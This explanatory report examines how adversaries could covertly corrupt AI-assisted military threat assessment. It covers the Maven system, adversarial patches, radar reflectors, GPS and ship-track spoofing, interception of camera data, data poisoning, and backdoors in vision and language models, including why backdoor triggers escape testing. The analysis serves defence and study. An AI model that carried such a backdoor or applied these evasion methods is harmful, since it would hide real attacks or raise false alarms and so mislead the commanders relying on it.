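# Covert manipulation of AI-assisted military threat assessment: missed attacks, false alarms and escalation

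## What is AI-assisted threat assessment, and how does it form its picture?

Threat assessment is the military task of judging whether an object, movement or report signals an attack or hostile intent, and how urgent it is. Air-defence crews, missile-warning centres and intelligence staffs all do this work, and machines have helped them for decades. In the 1980s, the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis already contained expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. These could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically once an operator had switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Newer systems instead use models trained on large collections of examples. Most of them are decision-support systems, which gather and rank information or propose actions while a human formally decides.

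The human decides using a picture that software has assembled. An adversary who could secretly interfere with that process might hide a real attack or show one that is not happening. How easy that would be depends heavily on the kind of system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. They distinguish models that recognise objects in sensor feeds from language models that draft briefings and reports. Both feed threat assessment, but they lose information in different places.

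### An unidentified aircraft

Suppose a coastal radar picks up an aircraft with no flight plan, 150 kilometres out. Before the commander sees it, the echo passes through the perception pipeline, which turns sensor data and reports into a threat picture through detection, classification, tracking and fusion. Some systems run these steps in a different order or several at once, but a typical sequence goes as follows.

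The radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and a tiny part of it bounces back. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo arriving after time t comes from a distance of ct/2; a delay of one millisecond means 150 kilometres. The antenna's direction gives the bearing, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar. The receiver passes only a stream of voltages to the later stages, so anything that produces the right voltages at the right moment will look to them like an aircraft.

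Hills, waves, rain and birds reflect radio energy too, often far more strongly than a distant aircraft. Signal-processing software filters out echoes from objects that are still or moving too slowly, and adds up the echoes from several pulses so that faint ones stand out from the noise. It outputs a grid of signal strengths, one for each combination of distance, direction and speed. If the filter has removed a slow, low drone along with the birds, no later stage can restore it.

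Detection software then compares every cell with a threshold, commonly a fixed margin above the average of the neighbouring cells. It turns each cell that exceeds the threshold into a detection, which consists of a position and a time. It discards the other cells, so later processing treats an echo just below the threshold the same as empty air.

Classification attaches a label such as airliner, bomber, cruise missile or drone. The classifier is now often a neural network, which typically gives each class in its training data a score, say 0.81 for airliner and 0.12 for bomber, with the scores adding up to one whatever the input. An object unlike anything in the training data therefore still gets a label, sometimes with a high score. The next stage receives the label and the score, but not the features of the echo that produced them or the examples used to train the model.

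A single detection is only a dot. Tracking software joins dots from successive sweeps by computing where the aircraft should be next, looking for a detection near that point, and correcting itself:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 in this simple form, and it is larger when the radar is precise relative to the prediction. The result is a track with a course, a speed and a margin of error. The track mostly averages away the individual measurements behind it, and detections that fitted no prediction are dropped or start tentative tracks of their own.

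Sensor fusion combines that track with other sources, such as a second radar, an infrared satellite, a transponder reply, a flight-plan database or an intercepted radio call. Agreement between sources raises confidence, but this is justified only if their errors are independent. If two sensors each report a non-existent object once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 10,000 cases. If both rely on the same clock or classifier, they could be wrong together in close to one in 100 cases, while the fused track is still assigned the confidence appropriate to one in 10,000. An officer who sees only the fused track cannot tell whether the sensors' errors are independent.

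Further software calculates a threat score from an object's speed, heading, height, time to the nearest defended site, and reply (or silence) when challenged electronically to identify itself. The system reports a threat when the score exceeds the alarm threshold. Because the score reduces a dozen facts to one number, a probable bomber flying away and an unknown object flying straight in could both score 0.7. The crew sees even less detail, only a symbol, a colour and a place in a list.

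The officer on duty can call the aircraft by radio, ask another unit to look, send up a fighter, or wait for a few more sweeps. These checks get new information from the aircraft itself, whereas each earlier stage worked only on the output of the one before. They take minutes. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers the 150 kilometres in ten minutes, while a missile at 6,000 kilometres an hour takes ninety seconds.

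### An intelligence report

Suppose that on the same morning an informant reports fuel trucks gathering at an airfield across the border. A system built around a language model splits the report into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. It stores these with its other inputs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, logistics data and plans as inputs, along with social-media feeds, commercially bought data and military chat.

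When an analyst asks whether an attack from that airfield is likely, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a possible version of such a product for targeting. It would combine intercepted calls between commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' posts about troop movements into a ranked list, with a confidence level and sources for each entry.

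If the search misses a passage, the analyst cannot tell from the answer that it is missing. Summarising also removes qualifications, so "an untested source claims" can become "reporting indicates". Three posts that copy one rumour can be mistaken for three witnesses. If the answer comes with its sources, the analyst can check what it says against them, but they are little help in finding what it leaves out.

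The radar chain delivers its output in seconds. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, sets a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, with two seconds preferred. A language model also answers within seconds, but the question it is given, whether a neighbour is preparing for war, usually stays open for hours or days. In principle, the analyst therefore has time to open the original report, but the volume of text makes this harder. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials' figure of about 6 million pages of text a day for one American system. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take 25,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

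The two kinds of system also draw on different sources. A radar chain relies mainly on instruments that the force or its allies own, so an adversary has to reach those instruments or the signals they receive. A language-model system may use text that anybody could have written. This gives an adversary more ways to interfere, but the defender generally has more time to check than with a radar chain, which allows little. The two kinds of system are also becoming less separate. The Defense Innovation Unit wants one product that fuses radar, live video, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports, which would combine the text system's openness to manipulation with the radar chain's short time for checking.

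### Misses, false alarms and covert alteration

A miss is a real threat that the system does not report. A false alarm is a reported threat that does not exist. For a threat score s and an alarm threshold T, the two error rates are:

miss rate = P(s ≤ T, given a real threat)

false-alarm rate = P(s > T, given no threat)

Raising the threshold T reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Only better sensors or a better model can reduce both. Because real attacks are rare, even a good system looks bad to its users. In an invented but not unrealistic example, a system scores 10,000 tracks a day, one of them hostile, with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will raise about ten false alarms for each real one, and its crew will learn that alarms are usually wrong. The threshold also matters to an adversary, who needs to change an object's score only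 enough to move it across T.

A covert alteration is a deliberate change to the pipeline's inputs, data, model or display that its users do not know about. Ordinary errors, by contrast, are not deliberate. The strike of 28 February 2026 on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, may have resulted from such an error. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. Al-Monitor (2026), citing media reports, describes the building as a former part of a military complex, so an outdated record could explain the mistake without any tampering, though the public evidence does not establish what part AI played. Testers can estimate how often ordinary errors occur by running the system on representative data. That estimate is of little use against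 a covert alteration, because the adversary chooses the occasion, and a system that is right 99.9% of the time can still be wrong when an error matters most.

Open jamming is deliberate, but the victim knows about it. A jammer floods the radar with noise, the display shows a blinded sector, and the crew can turn to other sensors or treat the jamming itself as a sign of attack. After a covert alteration, the display looks normal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the term "adversarial compromise" for deliberate corruption of AI-assisted systems. They also distinguish it from failures that arise without an enemy, such as a model that pursues a subtly wrong goal or an operator who trusts it too much.

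### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Its main publicly known use is targeting, so it more often helps people decide what to strike than judge whether they are under attack, but the machinery for both is much the same. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, computer-vision models find possible targets in drone and satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes, people check the labels, and a single map display combines the sources. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

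That single display replaced a lot of manual work. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. CSIS quotes him earlier in the year describing staff who moved detections between eight or nine systems by hand. The old arrangement was slow and prone to copying errors, but it also gave people several chances to notice that two systems disagreed. A fused map removes some of those chances.

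Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior official. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. Other armed forces have their own decision-support systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

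Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test so far. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said publicly in March that AI tools cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which fits the CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. Terrill cites unnamed defence officials as saying they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

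Sources differ on how AI contributed to the figure of 1,000 targets on the first day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) attributes the count of strikes to Central Command, and CSIS adds that Maven helped with them. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, states that the command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise those targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats Claude's role as something reported by the press, which seems the safer description. When Al-Monitor asked in the spring how Maven had performed, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment.

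Officials have confirmed that the military used AI, that Maven helped, and roughly how many targets the military struck. They have not published how many of those targets a model found first, or how many detections were wrong. Strike counts measure the pace of operations but not the accuracy of detections. The latest public accuracy figures are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same Army evaluations, according to War on the Rocks. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether that gap has closed since then.

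The language models behind such systems are changing too. CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024, and that Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until at least the spring of 2026. Anthropic then refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of the model, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May the department raised the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have reached agreements for classified use, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would reach Maven. The model that writes an analyst's summaries could therefore change without the analyst's screen looking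 any different.

### Missile warning and nuclear command

The public record on missile warning is much thinner. Agahi writes that existing American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi describes benefits the software could bring, but her account does not show that it entered service.

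In a call for proposals due by 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit acknowledges that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to keep threat models current. It asks for alerts with confidence scores and for data provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. The alerts are meant to support an analyst in the loop, a human "on the loop" who supervises and can intervene, or an automated workflow. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the interest in AI to a shortage of expensive interceptors, which forces crews to decide within moments where to use them.

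Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the use of AI in nuclear command is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it has some use in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, has listed AI integration among the tasks of the current nuclear modernisation, but this does not show where in the system AI would be used. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that predict an adversary's launch. No official has confirmed this in those terms.

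In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The pledge concerns the use of the weapons, so it would still allow software to detect, classify, fuse and score a warning before any person looked at it. The US government has not made public how much of that work trained models do today, what alarm threshold they use, or their error rate.

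## How can an adversary falsify what the sensors report?

An adversary can corrupt a threat picture by changing the software's inputs, without altering the software itself. Evasion changes what a sensor observes, for example by putting a pattern on a vehicle so that the model misjudges it. Spoofing sends a sensor or data link a false signal that it accepts as real. Poisoning and backdoors corrupt the model or its training data beforehand, which requires access that evasion and spoofing do not. This section covers evasion and spoofing, which leave the model unaltered, so inspecting its code or training data would not reveal them.

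### Adversarial examples

Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Let x be the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, y the correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change d such that:

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit. Researchers often set ε so low that a person sees no difference between the two images.

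Such small changes can be enough because an image has many pixels and their effects add up. In a very simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. With 10,000 pixels, weights of about 0.01 in size and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score moves by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.01. Neural networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in the image similarly enough for the same approach to work.

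To choose which way to change each pixel, the attacker has to know how the change will affect the score. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate this. In a black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute model and hopes that whatever fools the substitute also fools the real one. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research institute RAND, compared the two on a small network that labelled everyday pictures correctly 73% of the time. A white-box attack cut this to 8%, and a black-box attack in which the attacker had to guess both the network's design and its training data cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore helped only a little on this toy problem, though the researchers caution that results will vary from model to model.

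### Printed patterns seen from the air

Those attacks changed the pixels directly. An enemy on the ground usually cannot do that to a drone's camera, and has to change the object instead. The pattern must then work in whatever picture the camera happens to take, so the attacker looks for the d that minimises:

the average of s(t(x + d)) over many conditions t

The score s is the model's confidence that the object is there, and t stands for a combination of distance, angle, light, weather and printing error. Distance weakens the pattern especially, because a camera twice as far away captures it with a quarter as many pixels, and details smaller than a pixel blur into an average colour. A pattern that has to work in many conditions also tends to be weaker in each of them. If a radar is also tracking the object, the printed pattern may not affect its readings.

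Zhang and colleagues tested whether patches could fool three detection models when a drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The attacker had full knowledge of the models. Adding the patches digitally cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches also caused errors at low altitude, and in some frames the models reported one Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet (30 metres). The researchers estimate that hiding something from surveillance at realistic military distances could take patches at least the size of a football field, which rules out the method for moving vehicles.

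A newer experiment, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), got somewhat further. Woo and Lee filmed a car from about 40 and 60 metres, again with full knowledge of the detector. They compared a patch of about one square metre on the roof with long strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests the ground strips did best, lowering the detector's score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors the roof patch was more robust, cutting the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, so the digital tests were a poor guide to which attack to choose. Adding simulated weather while designing the patches did not reliably improve them.

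Such a drop causes a miss only if it takes the score below the alarm threshold. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31 with the patch, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it and one with a threshold of 0.15 would still report it. The experiment used only one detector, YOLOv3, released in 2018. Its distance of 60 metres is roughly double that at which RAND's patches worked, but still far below the height at which most military surveillance aircraft fly. It is realistic for a small drone, or for a weapon in the last second or two before impact.

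### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the best-known battlefield example, Russia covered aircraft with car tyres, which takes no mathematics. A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage, and later pictures show other types of aircraft covered in the same way. Nobody seriously disputes that Russia did this, but its reasons are less clear.

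A 2023 CNN report, reprinted as Saudi Gazette's *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, said the tyres might reduce the aircraft's heat signature or stop fragments from an explosion overhead. A NATO official told CNN that the alliance did not know whether they would have any effect. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* pointed to missiles such as Storm Shadow, which compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures. Tyres would break up the aircraft's outline in the infrared image. New paint schemes on Russian warships seemed to have a similar purpose.

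A year later, another War Zone article, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, reported that the American military had confirmed this explanation. The confirmation rests on one remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. According to the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer-vision models have difficulty with. In that passage she did not mention Russia, any test or an error rate. Her remark is decent evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but weak evidence of what Russian commanders intended and no evidence of how an actual missile would perform.

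In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with more than 100 smuggled drones. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes drones closing in on aircraft with tyres on their wings, including one of two A-50 radar planes. A spokesperson quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia* said neither the tyres nor the aircraft silhouettes painted on the runways had saved the planes. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the attackers had trained AI on museum aircraft. But the attack was not a clean test of the tyres either, because the footage does not show whether a model or a pilot steered any given drone at the end, and tyres would hardly have fooled a human pilot. The image-matching explanation is plausible, perhaps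 the most plausible one, but unproven, and nobody has published a measurement of how well the tyres work.

Moore's own concern was that an adversary can adapt faster than a model can be retrained. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, she pointed out, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day.

### Radar and radar images

Radar deception is much older than machine learning. A jammer can record a radar's pulse and send it back slightly late. A delay of ten microseconds makes a false aircraft appear on the radar 1.5 kilometres beyond the jammer. This could fool a human operator as well as a classifier.

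Attacks aimed at the model itself are more likely with synthetic-aperture radar (SAR). SAR combines echoes collected along the flight path of an aircraft or satellite into a detailed image, and works at night and through cloud. People find these images hard to read, so armed forces have a good reason to use a model to interpret them. Research on these attacks usually uses corner reflectors, which are arrangements of metal plates that send radar energy back towards its source. A foot-wide reflector can appear on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

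Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors on top of military vehicles. Their detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and correctly names objects, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%, so the trick may work only until the defender notices it.

Earlier work on such attacks assumed that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and searched for reflector arrangements that work across a range of angles. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target classifier, four reflectors fooled it 69.1% of the time. This too was a simulation, and the researchers note that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR recognition system.

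The two teams disagree about how noticeable the method would be. Zhang and colleagues argue that bright spots attract attention and could prompt a human review or a second look with a camera. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people read SAR images so poorly that the attacker has little need to be subtle. The chance of someone noticing also depends on which images people see. In RAND's scenario, they check only the images in which the software has found something. If it missed a vehicle and found nothing else in the image, nobody would see the reflectors' bright spots unless separate software flagged them.

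### Satellite navigation and ship tracking

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a spoofer who shifts the apparent arrival times by a few microseconds can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from.

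In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin used counterfeit GPS signals to mislead a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The signals, sent from roughly 600 metres away, made the hovering drone calculate that it was rising, so it descended until a safety pilot took over. The test was done at close range against a civilian receiver, so it does not show how often such attacks would succeed in general. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge.

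One danger for threat assessment is that a force may not know where its own sensors are. If a drone's recorded position is wrong, it will report every target in the wrong place, but the targets' tracks will look normal. Interference can also send an aircraft across a border, which looks deliberate. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the head of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming by Russia and Ukraine. Belarus is an ally of Russia, and interference has not been established in this case, let alone spoofing. The drones were probably Gerberas, which can carry explosives or serve as decoys, so even a correct identification would have left their purpose unclear.

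Ship tracking is easier to falsify. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no built-in way to verify that a message is true. In June 2021 public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that webcams had shown both ships still in port in Odesa. Nobody has publicly proved who created the false tracks. A coastal radar would have shown no ship at the reported position, so the forgery mainly threatened anyone relying on AIS alone. It was also believable, since HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea a few days later, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots.

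### Between the sensor and the model

An attacker who can intercept and alter data between the camera and the model does not need to print a patch that works at a distance and in bad weather. RAND's digital patches cut detection to nearly zero, which suggests how effective such an attack could be.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes HitM, an attack published in 2024 that intercepts and alters camera data before the computer's operating system processes it. HitM remains a laboratory result, because its developers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the object detector, and they used a driving simulator and a public photo collection. If software on the receiving computer digitally signs each image to establish its provenance, it will sign the altered images too, so the camera itself would have to create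 the signature.

Zhang and colleagues set this route aside because an enemy who has broken into the network could also do more destructive things there. That is reasonable if the enemy wants to do as much damage as possible, but one who wants to hide an approaching attack might well prefer to leave the display looking normal.

### Is ordinary deception easier?

RAND concludes that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. The attacker needs information about the model, cannot choose the sensor's distance or angle, and often has a simpler way to get the same result.

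Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", while listeners heard no difference. But the attack required full knowledge of the transcription model, and in a test over a real radio link even unaltered recordings arrived with too much static to transcribe. The team then tried to disguise speakers from software that normally identified them 82% of the time. The sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a 10% lower sampling rate, which people could not hear, to 32%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the sophisticated attack was built to fool transcription software, not speaker identification.

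Alhajjar, then at the US Military Academy at West Point, took the opposite view in an essay for a NATO-affiliated centre the same year. He calls adversarial attacks a tangible threat and argues that armed forces most want to use AI in places the enemy controls, where the enemy has the time and means to arrange the scene. His argument about motive and opportunity is good, but his examples are mostly laboratory results and road signs. RAND's field test is better evidence on whether a moving vehicle can be hidden from a distant aircraft, and Woo and Lee's results do not overturn it.

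Studies in the wider literature still often rely on assumptions that favour the attacker. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on camera-based perception, of which 20 assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model and 15 are purely digital.

RAND's argument about tracking is weaker. RAND calculates that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a model processing 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. This assumes that the identifications are evenly spread, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The model could then lose the vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds before identifying it in several frames in a row. The survey by Li and colleagues also includes attacks on the tracking software. One from 2020 causes a lasting failure by altering only a few frames,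 and a physical attack from 2024 needs no inside knowledge of the model. Researchers tested both on road-traffic footage, so it is unclear how well they would work against aerial surveillance.

The strongest part of RAND's case is sensor fusion. A printed patch doesn't affect radar, and a radar reflector doesn't affect a system that listens for radio calls, so an attacker has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. RAND adds that the fusion software has to be good, and cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Although nobody was attacking the car, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact and discarded her previous track each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

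An attacker can also fool several sensors at once if they respond to the same property of an object. In 2021 a team led by Yulong Cao designed an object whose shape hid it from both the camera and the lidar of self-driving software. They reported success rates above 90% when the attacker had full knowledge of the software, and they 3D-printed the object to check that the attack also worked in the physical world. This weakens the claim that fusion defeats such attacks, since one change of shape fooled two kinds of sensor. It does not show that anyone could fool an aerial camera, a SAR satellite and a radio intercept together, the combination RAND had in mind. Li and colleagues list the fragility of fusion among the field's overlooked challenges, so it is still an open question how well fusion protects against these attacks.

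Better recognition software could also make ordinary deception harder. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, according to The War Zone. In his view, a decoy now has to imitate the signature and daily routine of the real thing. Russia's painted bombers may therefore fail to fool an analyst who has a week of satellite images, even if they fool a simple missile seeker.

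RAND's study examined only ways of hiding objects and left decoys, which cause false alarms, for later work. The false tracks off Sevastopol required no knowledge of any model, only radio messages or data entries that tracking sites accepted. If ordinary deception is usually cheaper than adversarial patterns, as RAND argues, an adversary who wants to cause a false alarm has even less need for such patterns.

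## How can the model or its data be altered in advance?

Evasion and spoofing have to succeed at the moment of the attack, at whatever distance and in whatever weather the sensor is working. An adversary who can reach the model or its data earlier can prepare the error months ahead. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, or the documents it retrieves, to change its outputs. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a pattern, phrase or condition. Poisoning data is the most studied way to plant a backdoor, but someone who can edit the finished model can also write one directly into it.

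### What a backdoor does

Let f be the clean model, f′ the altered model, and T(x) an input x to which the attacker has added the trigger. The attacker wants:

f′(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs x

f′(T(x)) = y*

Here y* is the answer the attacker has chosen. If y* is "airliner", the model misses a bomber carrying the trigger. If y* is "cruise missile", a harmless object carrying the trigger causes a false alarm. The altered model rarely matches the clean one on every ordinary input, so Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe a backdoor by two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that f′ gets right, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce y*. An ideal backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

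Suppose a developer has 100,000 radar images for training a model, and an attacker poisons 0.2% of them by putting a faint mark on 200 of the bomber images and labeling them "airliner". Training reduces the model's errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The mark appears only with the label "airliner", so the model can remove its errors on those 200 images by learning that the mark means "airliner". It still learns from the other images what an unmarked bomber looks like.

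BadNets, an influential 2017 experiment, used a yellow square as the trigger. The altered model classified a stop sign with the square on it as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Later researchers made triggers harder to notice by using reflections, slight warping, or a different pattern for each image.

Everyday objects can also serve as backdoor triggers. In a 2022 attack on object detectors, listed by Abbasi and colleagues, a team led by Hua Ma used a T-shirt bought at a market. In most of the 19 test videos, the detector missed the person wearing it in nearly every frame, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. The trigger can look completely ordinary because the attacker trains the model to respond to it, whereas RAND's printed patches had to exploit weaknesses that the model already had.

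Ma's team filmed people with ordinary cameras, so the result does not carry over directly to tanks seen from a drone. Abbasi and colleagues note that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. In radar images, a particular arrangement of corner reflectors might serve as the trigger instead of a T-shirt, but this is hypothetical.

### Why a backdoor can wait for a crisis

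Testers run a model on representative inputs, and the trigger is absent from nearly all of them. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger by chance, the probability that n test inputs contain no trigger at all is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each test input has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. A test of 100,000 inputs still has about a 90% chance of missing it. The attacker can make the trigger less likely to appear in tests by choosing one that almost never occurs in peacetime.

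The attacker might place the trigger on the day of the attack, for example as a marking on an aircraft or a phrase in an intercepted message. This lets the attacker control the timing, but the trigger has to reach the sensor and survive the earlier stages of the perception pipeline. A trigger can also be a condition that arises by itself, such as a large number of hostile tracks at once. The attacker then doesn't have to send anything, so cutting the system off from outside networks would not prevent the backdoor from activating. In 2024 Sara Price and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that activated when the models saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Further safety training removed these backdoors fairly well, but it was less effective against backdoors with simpler triggers.

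A backdoor planted years ahead is risky for the attacker too, unless the attacker can renew it with each new version of the model. A large exercise might resemble a crisis closely enough to trigger it. The developers may retrain the model, or the force may replace it, as could happen to the language models behind Maven. The attacker usually cannot check whether the backdoor still works without risking exposure.

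### From the first data to the stored model

Developers need thousands of examples to train a model that identifies aircraft in radar images. Collecting and labelling these is expensive, so most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* by Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre for nuclear weapons and national security. An attacker can contribute to a public dataset without any access to the organisation that will use it.

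Armed forces also record their own data, but much of it shows the adversary's equipment, and the adversary decides how that equipment looks. In principle, an air force could put an unusual fitting only on its transport aircraft for several years, so that a rival's model came to associate the fitting with harmless flights, and then put it on a bomber. The air force would not need access to the rival's systems, and the dataset would show no tampering because every image would be genuine and every label correct. But the air force could not know whether the model had learned the association. Published "clean-label" experiments also use correct labels, but the researchers have usually altered the images slightly.

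To mislabel training images, an attacker needs access to the people or software that label them, which may mean access to a contractor. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 result in which changing only the labels was enough to plant a trigger. The mislabelled images stay in the dataset, where an inspector could find them. In the example of 200 poisoned images among 100,000, an inspector who opens 500 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The inspector may well take it for an ordinary mistake, since large datasets contain many.

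Software then rescales and cleans the data before training. A compromised software library could add noise to images or cut off the ends of texts at this stage, and could do the same once the model is in use. The stored originals would remain unaltered, and the evidence would be in the library's code.

Developers often start from a base model that someone else has trained on a large, general dataset. To exploit this, an attacker has to publish an attractive model or tamper with a popular one. In an attack called BadEncoder, researchers planted a backdoor in an image model, and the classifiers they built on it inherited the backdoor. A user whose own training data is clean would find no trace of the backdoor in that data. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. A checksum can confirm that a model is the one its publisher released,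 but not that the publisher's version was clean.

In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing models and datasets, and such files were still appearing there a year later. They contained malware that attacked the computer of whoever loaded them. These cases show that a repository can deliver a hostile file to developers, but not that anybody has used a repository to plant a backdoor in a model's judgement.

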